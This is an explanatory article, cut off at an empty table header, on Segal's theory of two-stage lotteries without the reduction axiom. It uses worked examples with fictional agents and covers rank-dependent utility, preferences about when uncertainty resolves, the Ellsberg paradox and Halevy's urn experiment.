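# Segal's Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom

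## What is the reduction axiom, and why does expected utility need it?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or should choose, when they are unsure of the outcome. Its standard rule for gambles with known probabilities is expected utility. The agent gives each possible prize a number (its utility), multiplies it by the prize's probability, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms chooses as if it followed this rule.

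Some gambles have other gambles as their prizes. Under the reduction axiom, an agent facing such a gamble multiplies the probabilities of the stages and cares only about the resulting probability of each final prize. This is a claim about preferences, although it looks more like arithmetic. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it was probably the critical axiom, as Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) recall in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, and hoped that someone would find a theory without it that allowed for a "specific utility or disutility of gambling". In *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, Uzi Segal (1990) studied what happens to expected utility when the agent does not combine the probabilities in this way.

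### Two raffle tickets and a coin

A simple lottery is a list of prizes and their probabilities, with a single draw determining the prize. Suppose a green raffle ticket has a 50% chance of paying $100, a blue one has a 10% chance of paying $100, and both otherwise pay nothing. Each ticket is a simple lottery. Someone flips a fair coin and hands over the green ticket on heads and the blue one on tails. The coin flip is a two-stage lottery (also called a compound lottery) because its prizes are simple lotteries. Its overall chance of paying $100 is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.1, or 30%.

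The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good. For every lottery to have one, preferences must be continuous, meaning roughly that tiny changes in the odds or prizes never make a lottery's value jump. If the agent also prefers more money to less, the certainty equivalent is unique.

Suppose Ann maximizes expected utility, and her utility from an amount of money is the square root of that amount in dollars. The green ticket gives her an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which is the utility of $25, so her certainty equivalent for the ticket is $25. By the same calculation, the blue ticket is worth $1 to her, and an ordinary raffle with a 30% chance of $100 is worth $9.

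Let p, q and r be simple lotteries, and let α be a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The mixture αp + (1−α)r is the simple lottery in which each prize's probability is α times its probability in p plus (1−α) times its probability in r. The two-stage lottery ⟨p, α; r, 1−α⟩ gives the lottery p with probability α and the lottery r otherwise. The symbol ≽ means "at least as good as", and ~ means "exactly as good as".

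- Reduction: a two-stage lottery is exactly as good as the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. ⟨p, α; r, 1−α⟩ ~ αp + (1−α)r, and likewise with more tickets.
- Mixture independence: mixing p and q with the same r, in the same proportion and into one simple lottery, keeps their order. p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r.
- Compound independence: replacing the ticket q by a better ticket p improves any two-stage lottery. p ≽ q if and only if ⟨p, α; r, 1−α⟩ ≽ ⟨q, α; r, 1−α⟩. Later papers often call this recursivity.
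- Time neutrality: if all the uncertainty resolves in one stage, it does not matter which. If p pays x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, then ⟨p, 1⟩ ~ ⟨x₁, p₁; …; xₙ, pₙ⟩, where each xᵢ on the right is a ticket that pays xᵢ for sure.

The two independence axioms concern different objects, although they look like one axiom in two notations and informal defences of expected utility often use them interchangeably. Mixture independence involves only simple lotteries, so an experimenter could test it without using two-stage lotteries. Compound independence compares two-stage lotteries with each other, but does not determine how any of them compares with a simple lottery that has the same final odds.

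Ben shows how different they are. To value a lottery with two prizes, he squares the probability of the better prize, multiplies the result by the difference between the prizes, and adds the worse prize. This is a case of rank-dependent utility, which also covers lotteries with more than two prizes. The next section explains it. Ben agrees with Ann about everything so far, valuing the green ticket at $25, the blue one at $1, and the 30% raffle at $9.

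Mixing the green ticket half and half with a sure $100, all in one draw, gives a 75% chance of $100, which Ben values at 0.5625 × $100 = $56.25. Mixing a sure $25 with the $100 in the same way gives an even chance of $25 or $100, which he values at $25 + 0.25 × $75 = $43.75. He was indifferent between the green ticket and a sure $25, so he violates mixture independence by valuing the first mixture $12.50 more than the second.

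Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether Ben gets the green ticket (heads) or $100 (tails). If he prices the ticket at $25 before he considers the coin, he sees an even chance of $25 or $100, which he values at $43.75. A coin flip between $25 and $100 is also worth $43.75 to him, so compound independence holds in the same case where mixture independence fails.

### From the axioms to expected utility

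Segal states that reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility. The proof is short and relies on the standard assumptions that the agent can compare any two lotteries and has transitive preferences.

Suppose p ≽ q. By compound independence, ⟨p, α; r, 1−α⟩ ≽ ⟨q, α; r, 1−α⟩. By reduction, the left side is exactly as good as αp + (1−α)r and the right side is exactly as good as αq + (1−α)r. Transitivity then gives αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r. Each step also holds in reverse, so the agent satisfies mixture independence.

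The rest is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Let b be the best prize and w the worst. By continuity, each prize x is as good as a gamble that pays b with some probability u(x) and w otherwise. Take a lottery that pays x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Mixture independence lets the agent replace each prize in turn with its equivalent gamble without changing the lottery's value. Only b and w then remain, and the chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). The agent prefers a higher chance of b, so it ranks lotteries by this sum, which is their expected utility.

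This argument uses reduction only once, to turn a statement about two-stage lotteries into one about mixtures of simple lotteries. Without reduction, compound independence does not constrain preferences over simple lotteries.

This matters for interpreting the best-known evidence against expected utility. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, retell an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, with prizes in Israeli pounds. Most respondents preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, yet most also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Under mixture independence, dividing both chances of winning by four should not change the order, so these choices violate it. To tell which of the other two axioms failed, we could offer the people who made both choices a one-in-four chance of winning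 a ticket, and let them choose whether the ticket is for the sure 3,000 or the 80% chance of 4,000. Those who still want the 3,000 ticket satisfy compound independence and break reduction, while those who switch break compound independence. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Reduction of Compound Lotteries with Objective Probabilities*, point out that a failure of mixture independence means at least one of the other two axioms has failed, and that it is far from obvious which.

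### Either axiom alone permits almost anything

Economists often drop mixture independence but still assume that preferences respect stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every prize level, and a higher chance for some level. Any continuous preference over simple lotteries that respects dominance can be represented by a function V. There are two ways to extend V to a two-stage lottery Q that gives tickets q₁, …, qₙ with probabilities α₁, …, αₙ.

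One way to value a two-stage lottery Q is to multiply the probabilities of the two stages and set V(Q) = V(α₁q₁ + … + αₙqₙ). This method satisfies reduction by construction and places no restrictions on V.

The other way is to work stage by stage. Each ticket qᵢ is replaced by its certainty equivalent c(qᵢ), and V(Q) is the value of the simple lottery that pays c(q₁), …, c(qₙ) with probabilities α₁, …, αₙ. Compound independence holds because swapping one ticket for a better one raises that ticket's certainty equivalent and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the new simple lottery dominates the old one and V rises. Again, V can be any continuous function that respects dominance.

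Dekel and colleagues add that the stage-by-stage extension is the only continuous and monotonic one that satisfies compound independence. This holds if the agent is also time neutral, which their construction assumes. An agent who treats first-stage risk differently from second-stage risk can satisfy compound independence in other ways, as Carol's example will show below.

Ann values the original coin flip between the green and blue tickets at $9 under either extension. Ben also values it at $9 if he multiplies the probabilities through. If he instead evaluates it stage by stage, he faces an even chance of $25 or $1, which he values at $1 + 0.25 × $24 = $7. Even with unlimited data on how Ben chooses among simple lotteries, an observer could not tell whether to expect $9 or $7.

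If someone with Ben's tastes multiplies through, replacing a prize with one he prefers can make the whole gamble worth less to him. Ben prefers a sure $26 to the green ticket. Yet when he multiplies through, a coin flip between the green ticket and $100 is worth $56.25 to him, while the same coin flip with $26 in place of the green ticket is worth only $44.50.

Zimper (2008), in *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries*, proves that this does not depend on the particular numbers. For an agent who reduces compound lotteries at every depth (lotteries over lotteries over lotteries, and so on), independence is equivalent to respecting stochastic dominance among compound lotteries, where the agent's own preferences determine which ticket counts as the higher prize. So a theorist who gives up independence because of the experiments, but keeps dominance because it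 seems undeniable, has to specify which kind of dominance they mean. Ben can multiply through the probabilities and respect dominance over money, but he cannot also respect dominance over tickets.

### What Kreps and Porteus keep

Reduction can also fail for someone who maximizes expected utility within each stage but cares when uncertainty resolves. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (Kreps and Porteus, 1978) had already given axioms for such preferences. *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution* (Chew and Epstein, 1989) gives an example of why they can be reasonable. A doctoral student is about to leave for a month in France, and the examiners have graded the exams but not yet published the results. Some students would want to know their results before they travel, and others would rather wait.

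In the two-stage setting, with everything else fixed, the Kreps–Porteus agent computes the expected utility of each ticket, transforms that number by an increasing function φ, and takes the expectation of the transformed numbers over the first stage:

V(Q) = α₁φ(E[u | q₁]) + … + αₙφ(E[u | qₙ]).

The agent prefers early resolution if φ is convex (curving upwards) and late resolution if φ is concave. If φ is linear, the agent's preferences follow ordinary expected utility, and the reduction axiom holds.

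Carol has Ann's square-root utility for second-stage risk, and her φ is squaring, which makes her risk neutral about first-stage risk. She values the tickets at $25 and $1, as Ann and Ben do, and the coin flip at their average, $13. A 30% chance of $100 is worth $9 to her if the draw comes in the second stage and $30 if it comes in the first. The table compares the three agents, including both versions of Ben.

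| Agent | Reduction | Compound independence | Mixture independence | Time neutrality | Worth of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes | yes | $9 |
| Ben, multiplying through | yes | no | no | yes | $9 |
| Ben, stage by stage | no | yes | no | yes | $7 |
| Carol | no | yes | yes, within each stage | no | $13 |

When Ben works stage by stage, he follows Segal's model. Dillenberger (2010), in *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior*, restates the model as a representation theorem. A continuous preference that favours more money satisfies time neutrality and compound independence exactly when the agent values each ticket by its certainty equivalent under a function V, and then values the first stage with the same V. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, calls this family recursive nonexpected utility, and reserves the term recursive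 expected utility for agents like Carol, who have a separate utility function for each stage.

Keeping both time neutrality and mixture independence within each stage would bring reduction back. If Carol became time neutral, her two utility functions would have to rank all one-draw lotteries alike, which makes φ a straight line. The first-stage value then becomes α₁E[u | q₁] + … + αₙE[u | qₙ], which is the expected utility of the lottery she would get by multiplying the probabilities through. Anyone who wants compound independence without reduction therefore has to drop one of the two assumptions. Kreps and Porteus drop time neutrality, while Segal drops mixture independence.

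Time neutrality, which applies only to uncertainty that resolves all at once, is weaker than the condition Chew and Epstein call timing indifference. Under timing indifference, an agent does not mind whether a coin that chooses between two risky prospects is tossed early or late, even though an early toss leaves the chosen prospect to be resolved later. This amounts to reduction in real time. Chew and Epstein show that, together with continuity and a consistency axiom similar to compound independence, it implies that second-period preferences satisfy expected utility. Dillenberger uses an example to separate concern about when uncertainty resolves from concern about whether it resolves gradually. An anxious student may want the final grade as soon as possible, yet prefer waiting for it to hearing the grade for each question separately.

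### When reduction almost holds

People miscalculate, so it is worth asking how much of expected utility survives if the axioms hold only approximately. Chambers and Echenique give an answer with explicit bounds. Score each simple lottery p by the chance u(p) of the best prize (with the worst prize otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good. This is the scale from the proof above. Their axiom of ε-reduction is that, for any lotteries p and q and any mixing weight λ,

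|u(λp + (1−λ)q) − [λu(p) + (1−λ)u(q)]| < ε.

In other words, the score of a mixture differs from the average of the scores by less than ε. Given continuity and two mild conditions on the best and worst prizes, some expected-utility function ℓ agrees with u on every sure prize. On a lottery with k possible prizes, where k is at least two, ℓ differs from u by less than (k−1)ε. The proof builds the lottery one prize at a time. Each mixing step adds an error below ε, and k prizes take k−1 steps. If there are d+1 prizes in all, the gap is less than dε on every lottery. Conversely, if such an ℓ lies within ε of u, the agent satisfies the axiom with 4ε in place of ε.

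With three prizes and ε = 0.02, the agent is within 0.04 of expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. With eleven prizes and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1, the whole length of the scale, so the theorem gives no information about lotteries that use all eleven. The Kahneman–Tversky choices need only a small correction. Chambers and Echenique use a version of cumulative prospect theory, a leading descriptive model of risky choice, with parameters that other researchers estimated from data. They find that raising the 25% chance of 3,000 to 27% is enough to remove the conflict, though they say this result concerns those four lotteries and not the model's behaviour everywhere. They also relax mixture independence directly, by letting the mixing weight shift by less than ε, which gives a weaker guarantee of (d+1)²ε.

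The name "ε-reduction" can mislead, though. Every lottery in the axiom is simple, so the axiom is an approximate form of mixture independence, and an agent can multiply the probabilities correctly and still violate it. For example, on a scale from $0 to $100, Ben scores a sure $25 at 0.5 and a sure $100 at 1, but he scores the even mixture of them at about 0.66, where the average is 0.75. He therefore violates the axiom for any ε below 0.088. This is true whether he reduces or works stage by stage, because his choices among simple lotteries are the same either way.

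## How does Segal value a two-stage lottery without the reduction axiom?

Segal keeps compound independence but replaces reduction with time neutrality. Together with continuity and a preference for more money over less, these axioms lead to stage-by-stage evaluation.

By compound independence, replacing the second-stage lotteries with their certainty equivalents, one at a time, does not change the value of the two-stage lottery. Once all are replaced, only the first stage is uncertain, so by time neutrality the agent values the two-stage lottery the same as a simple lottery over those certainty equivalents.

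Dillenberger shows in a lemma that the axioms imply respect for stochastic dominance. The assumption about money is only that a larger sure amount is better, for example, that $20 is better than $10. By compound independence, replacing a sure $10 with a sure $20 in any two-stage lottery improves that lottery. By time neutrality, the same holds for the prizes of a simple lottery, and a series of such improvements can turn a lottery into any lottery that dominates it.

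### Rank-dependent utility

The axioms leave open the function V that values simple lotteries. Segal's preferred choice is rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982 under the name anticipated utility. List the prizes from worst to best as x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Let u be an increasing utility function, and let f be an increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Then

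V = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] f(p₂ + … + pₙ) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] f(pₙ).

The formula starts with the utility of the worst prize, since the agent is certain to get at least that. It then adds the increase in utility from each prize to the next better one, weighted by the transformed probability, f(p), of getting that better prize or one above it. If f(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. Ben's rule is the case where u(x) = x and f(p) = p².

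The rule respects dominance because it transforms the probability of receiving at least a given prize, not the probability of each prize separately. For example, f(p) = p/(2−p) turns one half into one third. An agent who applied it to each prize separately would value an even chance of $100 or $101 at about $67, less than a sure $100.

Suppose Dan uses this f properly, with u(x) = x. A single draw with a 50% chance of $100 is worth $33.33 to him. Now suppose he instead gets one of two tickets, chosen by a fair coin flip. One has a 75% chance of $100 and the other a 25% chance, so his overall chance of $100 is still 50%. Dan prices the better ticket at 0.75/1.25 × $100 = $60 and the worse one at 0.25/1.75 × $100 = $14.29. He then values an even chance of $60 or $14.29 at $14.29 + ⅓ × $45.71 = $29.52.

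The table varies the two tickets and holds the overall chance of $100 at 50%.

| Chances of $100 on the two tickets | Worth of the coin flip to Dan |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | $33.33 |
| 60% and 40% | $30.95 |
| 75% and 25% | $29.52 |
| 90% and 10% | $30.78 |
| 100% and 0% | $33.33 |

The coin makes no difference in the top row and fully determines the outcome in the bottom row. Dan, being pessimistic, therefore marks the gamble down at only one draw in each of these rows, and its value is the same in both, as time neutrality requires. In between, he marks it down at both draws. An agent who multiplied the probabilities through would value the gamble at $33.33 in every row.

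### Dominance in place of reduction

So far, rank-dependent utility is just one convenient choice of V. In the second half of the 1990 paper, Segal derives it from axioms that replace reduction with weaker assumptions.

For a simple lottery X, the upper set contains the lotteries that dominate X, and the lower set contains the lotteries that X dominates. Segal's compound dominance axioms compare two-stage lotteries by the probability they assign to these sets. One such rule is that a two-stage lottery A is at least as good as another, B, if A assigns every upper set at least as much probability as B does.

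Anyone who accepts reduction and ordinary stochastic dominance has to accept this upper-set rule. The tickets with at least a 40% chance of paying $50 or more form an upper set, because they are the tickets at least as good, by dominance, as one that pays $50 with a 40% chance and the worst prize otherwise. The same is true for any other percentage and prize. If A gives all these sets at least as much probability as B does, then the average chance of reaching $50, or any other amount, is at least as high across A's tickets as across B's. These averages are the final odds we get by multiplying through the two stages, so A's final odds are at least as good as B's.

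The upper-set rule does not imply reduction. Carol averages the squares of the tickets' expected utilities, which violates reduction but obeys the upper-set rule. A ticket's squared expected utility is a weighted sum of products, each the ticket's chance of reaching one prize level times its chance of reaching another. The average of every such product can only rise when upper sets gain probability. Segal proves that all the compound dominance axioms in the paper are strictly weaker than reduction.

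Suppose that in lottery A, a coin flip determines which of two tickets you get, one with an even chance of $50 or $100 and the other with an even chance of $0 or $50. In lottery B, the coin flip determines whether you get $50 for sure or a ticket with an even chance of $0 or $100. Both lotteries give $100 a quarter of the time, $50 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the reduction axiom requires indifference between them.

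A's better ticket dominates both of B's tickets, so it belongs to every upper set that contains either of them. Any upper set containing both of B's tickets also contains A's worse one. Under the upper-set rule, A is therefore at least as good as B. The mirror-image rule says that a lottery with less probability on every lower set is at least as good. By the same reasoning in reverse, this rule makes B at least as good as A. An agent who accepts both rules must be indifferent between A and B, as reduction would also require, but doesn't need to multiply any probabilities.

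Dan values A at $33.33 and B at $38.89, so he is far from indifferent. For an agent who applies rank-dependent utility stage by stage, indifference between these two coin flips requires f(½) = ½ (leaving aside the extreme case where f(½) = 1). Together, the two rules therefore remove the distortion at one half, which makes it easier to see how dominance axioms could lead to expected utility.

Segal's first main theorem in this part axiomatizes expected utility without the reduction axiom, and the second gives a new axiomatization of rank-dependent utility. Expected utility is the special case of rank-dependent utility in which f(p) = p, so the first theorem needs stronger conditions overall. Segal concludes that rank-dependent utility is, to a certain extent, a natural extension of expected utility.

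However, the word "dominance" makes these axioms sound safer than they are. Under ordinary dominance, swapping a worse ticket for a better one is an improvement. Neither A nor B can be obtained from the other by such a swap, so Dan can reject one of the two rules and still accept every improvement to a single ticket.

A separate dispute concerned a more general theorem that Segal published in 1989. It represented preferences by a measure, or generalized area, of the region above the graph of a lottery's cumulative probabilities against money. In rank-dependent utility this measure is a product, so each term of the formula multiplies a width, u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁), by a height, the transformed chance of reaching xᵢ. Wakker (1993), in *Counterexamples to Segal's measure representation theorem*, distinguished several notions of continuity and gave examples that refute the theorem as Segal stated it.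 Clemens Puppe found the mistake independently.

Segal (1993), in *The measure representation*, accepted the criticism, corrected the continuity conditions, and addressed a second gap. The general axioms allow the measure to be unbounded, so the representation holds only on parts of the space of lotteries, although these parts can come arbitrarily close to the whole. The extra axioms in the 1989 and 1990 papers make the measure a product, which gives rank-dependent utility, and also keep it bounded. Wakker's counterexamples therefore affect the general measure theorem but not the 1990 axiomatization, though any proof that relies on the 1989 theorem needs the corrected continuity conditions.

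### Would the agent always prefer a single draw?

Dan's table suggests that someone who underweights good outcomes will dislike learning the result in two steps. Segal (1987), in *The Ellsberg Paradox and Risk Aversion*, and again in the 1990 paper, shows that this holds for a simple family of gambles if f is convex and its elasticity (the percentage change in f(p) when p rises by one per cent) never falls as p rises. These gambles have only two possible prizes, and the first draw either decides the prize or gives a ticket for the second draw. Under these conditions, the gamble loses value as its two stages move away from certainty.

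Elasticity's role is clearest when the agent gets a ticket with probability a, the ticket pays $100 with probability b, and every other path pays nothing. Dan values this two-stage gamble at f(a)f(b) × $100 and a single draw that pays $100 with probability ab at f(ab) × $100. If the elasticity of f never falls as the probability rises, f(ab) is at least as large as f(a)f(b). When a and b are both one half, Dan values the two-stage gamble at $11.11 and the single draw at $14.29. Ben is a borderline case because his elasticity is 2 everywhere. He squares probabilities, and a²b² equals (ab)², so he values the two gambles equally.

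Dillenberger asked when an agent prefers every two-stage lottery, with any number of prizes, to be resolved in a single draw. The answer is negative certainty independence, a condition on simple lotteries alone. Under this condition, if a lottery p is at least as good as a sure amount x, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion never makes the mixture containing x better. Mixture independence would also preserve the preference when x is better than p. The weaker condition lets a sure amount lose its special appeal when it becomes part of a gamble.

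The proof that the two are equivalent starts with the simple lottery that pays c(q₁), …, c(qₙ), which the agent faces after pricing the tickets. Since q₁ is exactly as good as c(q₁), negative certainty independence implies that putting q₁ back in place of c(q₁) cannot make the mixture worse. Replacing the other tickets' prices in the same way gives the single draw with the multiplied-out odds, which is therefore at least as good as the original simple lottery. For the converse, suppose p is at least as good as x, but a mixture containing x is better than the same mixture containing p. Then a two-stage lottery that holds p as a ticket and pays the other prizes outright is better than its single-draw version.

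This links attitudes to gradual news with a well-studied pattern in ordinary choices. Under negative certainty independence, anyone who takes an 80% chance of 4,000 over a sure 3,000 must also take a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Dillenberger cites a 1989 experiment by John Conlisk in which 119 of 236 subjects violated expected utility on a pair of Allais questions, but only 16 of those 119 did so in the direction the condition forbids. This support is limited to gains, since experiments with losses have found the opposite pattern, which conflicts with the condition.

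Dillenberger proves that a rank-dependent agent who satisfies negative certainty independence must be an expected-utility maximizer. Applying the condition twice shows that if a lottery is as good as a sure $100, any mixture of the two must also be worth $100. David Bell and Peter Fishburn had already proved that rank-dependent utility has this property only when it reduces to expected utility.

Dillenberger's counterexample uses Ben's rule. Scaled up to dollars, the prizes are $0, $100 and $200. A ticket with a 70.7% chance of $200 is worth $100 to Ben, so a coin flip between that ticket and a sure $100 is also worth $100 if he evaluates it stage by stage. A single draw with the same final odds is worth only $85.36 to him. Ben strictly prefers the two-stage version, even though his f meets Segal's conditions. Dan also strictly prefers it. A two-thirds chance of $200 is worth $100 to him,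 and the coin flip between it and a sure $100 is worth $100 in two stages and $91.43 in one.

So Segal's conditions do not extend beyond two prizes, and no stronger condition on f could fix this without bringing back expected utility. This does not affect the 1987 and 1990 results about two-prize gambles.

Other choices of V do favour a single draw everywhere. Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion is one. Suppose Eve values a lottery at the number v that solves

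v = the sum of p(x) × x over prizes up to v, plus the sum of p(x) × (x + v)/2 over prizes above v.

Eve counts only half of any gain beyond what the lottery is worth to her. For a p chance of $100 and nothing otherwise, this gives v = 100p/(2−p), which is also Dan's value. Eve and Dan agree on every lottery with two prizes, and so on every row of the table, but they can differ when there are three. Eve values the single-draw version of the $200 gamble at $100, the same as the two-stage version. An experiment that used only two-prize lotteries could not distinguish them, although Eve always weakly prefers a single draw and Dan does not.

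### Paying to avoid news

The same preferences determine how much Dan values information. Being told which of the 75% and 25% tickets he holds, when he can't act on the answer, lowers the value of his position from $33.33 to $29.52. He would therefore pay up to $3.81 to remain ignorant until the final draw. Dillenberger calls this sum the gradual resolution premium. Being told straight away whether he has won doesn't lower the value of his position.

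News is usually useful because it lets people change what they do. Dillenberger models this by letting the agent choose an action after a signal and before the uncertainty resolves. Under the axioms of the stage-by-stage model, preferring a single draw is equivalent to ranking perfect information at least as high as any other information, whatever the actions and payoffs. Perfect information allows the best plan in every state and leaves nothing to resolve later. Partial information may be worse than none if its value for planning is less than the premium.

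Edward Schlee showed in 1990 that, for rank-dependent agents, perfect information is never worse than no information. That result doesn't settle how perfect information compares with partial information, and Ben's $200 gamble shows that partial information can be better. When he has no action to take, Ben values the gamble at $100 if he learns only which ticket he has, but at $85.36 if he learns the prize at once.

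### More stages and more repetitions

The premium can grow without limit relative to the gamble's remaining value. Suppose Dan wins $100 if most of an odd number of fair coin tosses come up heads. His overall chance is one half, however many tosses there are. But he works backwards through the tosses and gives the better continuation a weight of one third at each one, so he values the gamble at what its expected value would be if the coin landed heads a third of the time. One toss is worth $33.33 to him, three tosses $25.93, eleven tosses $12.21 and 101 tosses about three cents.

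Dillenberger proves more generally that, for any agent who gives the better of two prizes less weight than its probability, any lottery can be split into enough stages to bring its value as close as one likes to that of its worst prize. This holds for Eve as well as Dan, so consistently preferring single draws does not prevent it. The result suggests that people group some draws together, since hardly anyone would sell an even chance of $100 for three cents because it depended on 101 quick coin tosses. The model takes the division into stages as given, so much of its content depends on how the analyst makes that division.

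Safra and Segal (2021), in *Large Compound Lotteries*, compare how an agent ranks compound lotteries by multiplying the probabilities through and by using certainty equivalents. Outside expected utility, the two full rankings always differ. Under some conditions, however, they agree on almost any given pair of lotteries once each is repeated enough times. An insurer with thousands of similar contracts might then be able to ignore the choice of method, while someone facing a single two-stage gamble could not.

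## Does this explain the Ellsberg paradox, and do people choose this way?

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed a choice between bets on two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour. The other could have any mix, and the agent knows nothing more about it. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has the chosen colour. Machina and Siniscalchi report in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (2013) that people typically do not mind which colour they bet on, but prefer either bet on the known urn to either bet on the unknown one.

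No assignment of probabilities to the colours fits these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red from the known urn must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. By the same reasoning, they must think that black has less than a 50% chance too, but the two chances have to add up to 100%. This contradiction is the Ellsberg paradox. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity, and they call the preference for the known urn ambiguity aversion.

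### The unknown urn as a two-stage lottery

Segal proposed in 1987 that the agent assigns probabilities to the possible mixes of colours in the unknown urn. The first stage settles the mix and the second stage draws the ball, so a bet on this urn is a two-stage lottery. An agent who combined the two stages by multiplying their probabilities, and had no reason to favour either colour, would calculate a 50% chance of winning and be indifferent between the urns. But the agent need not be indifferent if they value the bet stage by stage.

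Dan, whose rule is f(p) = p/(2−p) with u(x) = x, bets on a smaller urn of ten balls. He thinks every number of winning balls from 0 to 10 is equally likely. If there are k winning balls, his ticket is worth 100k/(20−k) dollars to him, which is $5.26 for one ball, $33.33 for five and $81.82 for nine. He values a lottery over the eleven equally likely amounts at $28.37, less than the $33.33 at which he values a bet on an urn with exactly five winning balls. These values are the same whichever colour he picks, so he prefers the known urn for either colour, as Ellsberg's subjects do.

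Theorem 4.2 of the 1987 paper, which Halevy restates, gives three general conditions for this preference. The first two, already familiar, are that f is convex and that its elasticity never falls as p rises. The third is that the elasticity never rises for f̄(p) = 1 − f(1−p), the weight the agent gives to losing when the chance of losing is p. Dan meets all three conditions, since his elasticities are 2/(2−p) for f and 1/(1+p) for f̄.

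Ellsberg's other well-known example shows what each elasticity condition does. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Suppose Dan thinks the 60 balls are either all black or all yellow, with even odds.

- A bet on red is a single draw with a one-third chance, worth $20. A bet on black is a coin flip between nothing and a two-thirds chance, and Dan values it at $16.67. The first stage can lose the bet outright, and the condition on f makes the single draw better.
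- A bet on "black or yellow" is a single draw with a two-thirds chance, worth $50. A bet on "red or yellow" is a coin flip between a sure $100 and a one-third chance, worth $46.67. The first stage can win the bet outright, and here the condition on f̄ does the work.

The same function makes Dan cautious about a plain raffle and makes him avoid the unknown urn. He has no separate attitude toward ambiguity, and Segal concludes that in this framework "risk and ambiguity are almost identical".

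But Dan's discount depends heavily on his beliefs about the two-colour urn, which nobody observes. If he were sure that it held balls of only one colour, with even odds on which, his bet would be worth $33.33 again and he would be indifferent between the urns. His discount is largest for beliefs between this extreme and certainty about the mix.

The theorem also covers only bets with one good and one bad prize. Evren (2017), in *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse*, gives an example with four states in which Segal's conditions do not produce ambiguity aversion. Evren proves that the stage-by-stage model guarantees ambiguity aversion, for every belief and any number of states, exactly when the agent's preferences over simple lotteries satisfy negative certainty independence, as Eve's do but Dan's do not.

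Evren also notes that in Segal's model, anyone who makes Ellsberg's choices must violate expected utility even when the odds are known, because reduction can fail only if mixture independence fails. Most theories of ambiguity do not make this prediction, but Mark Dean and Pietro Ortoleva did find a significant correlation between the two kinds of behaviour.

### Two rival explanations

The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, also has the agent assign probabilities to the possible mixes. It values a bet by using these as the first-stage probabilities in the Kreps–Porteus formula. The agent is ambiguity averse if φ is concave. Suppose Frank has u(x) = x and φ(x) = √x. A bet on the known ten-ball urn is worth $50 to him. A bet on the unknown urn is worth $41.72 if he thinks every number of winning balls is equally likely, and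 $25 if he is certain that the urn holds only one colour. His discount keeps growing as the possible mixes spread out, whereas Dan's grows and then disappears.

Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, offer an explanation based on habit. Outside the laboratory, one unknown often governs several outcomes, which they call bundling. If someone draws two balls from an urn, replacing the first, and gets a prize for each winning ball, an urn known to hold half winning balls pays both prizes a quarter of the time and one prize half the time. An urn whose balls are all one unknown colour pays both prizes or neither. A risk-averse person has good reason to avoid the second urn, and may go on avoiding it when there is only one draw and that reason no longer applies.

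### Halevy's four urns

Halevy designed an experiment in which these theories predict different prices. Each of four urns held ten balls:

- the known urn, with five red and five black;
- the unknown urn;
- the uniform urn, where a ticket drawn from a bag numbered 0 to 10 set the number of red balls;
- the one-colour urn, where a similar draw made all ten balls red or all ten black.

Subjects chose a colour for each urn and then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. A computer generated a random offer for each bet. Subjects received the offer if it was above their stated price and played the bet otherwise. In the first round, 104 people at the University of British Columbia played for 2 Canadian dollars per urn. In the second, 38 students played for $20 per urn, with physical draws, randomized order and more practice at setting prices.

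Across both rounds, 23 subjects reduced compound lotteries, setting the same price for the known, uniform and one-colour urns. Of these, 22 were also ambiguity neutral, pricing the unknown urn the same as the known one. Of the 119 who did not reduce compound lotteries, only 6 were neutral. If the two traits were unrelated, we would expect four or five of the 23 to be neutral.

The association is striking, but the measure overstates it somewhat. Both tests require prices exactly equal to that of the known urn, so a subject who prices that urn carelessly fails both. Also, 17 of the 22 priced every bet at exactly half the prize, perhaps only because it was a convenient round number. Halevy found that the association remained significant without these 17.

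Halevy next asked which theory fitted the subjects who did not reduce compound lotteries. Segal's model implies equal prices for the known and one-colour urns, because only one draw in each is risky, and a lower price for the uniform urn if the agent dislikes ambiguity. Under bundling, or the smooth formula extended to draws with known odds, the uniform urn's price lies between the other two. Without that extension, the smooth model implies the same price for all three urns, because Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji intended φ only for an agent's own beliefs.

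| | Known | Unknown | Uniform | One-colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
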